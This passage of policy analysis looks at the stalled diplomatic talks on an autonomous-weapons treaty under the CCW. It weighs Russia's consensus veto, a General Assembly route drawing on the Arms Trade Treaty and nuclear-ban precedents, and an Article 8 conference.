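The concessions probably kept the talks alive. Russia refused the word "negotiate" even with an agreed set of elements, and was very unlikely to accept a more ambitious mandate without one. If the September session had collapsed, the November conference would most likely have renewed the old mandate or agreed on none at all.

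However, there is little sign that the concessions made either power more flexible. Russia began the conference by blocking its agenda, and the treaty's supporters spent the last night making more concessions. Austria had warned in September that another deliberative mandate would not solve the outstanding issues. The new mandate is somewhat better than that because it requires a draft and a recommendation by a fixed date. But Singapore's approach still depends on the military powers eventually agreeing to more.

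### The General Assembly and Article 8

The General Assembly can decide by majority. Løvold reported that on 29 October its First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and China abstained. The committee was asking the convention's parties to act, so the vote does not show that 163 governments would support negotiating in New York. South Africa, South Korea and India had warned against parallel talks.

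The Assembly has previously adopted a treaty that failed to win consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour but never ratified the treaty. In 2017, by contrast, 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons at a conference the Assembly had called, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would resemble the nuclear ban more than the Arms Trade Treaty, because two of the main military powers object to any such treaty and there is no finished text to vote on.

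Supporters of negotiations could seek a conference under Article 8 of the convention. The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September were five more than the article requires. As Stop Killer Robots points out, the conference would be open to all states, including those outside the convention. But the article provides that such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner" as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore attend and claim a veto there too. A separate treaty conference, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, could set its own voting rules, but it would probably not include the states that Singapore wanted to keep involved.
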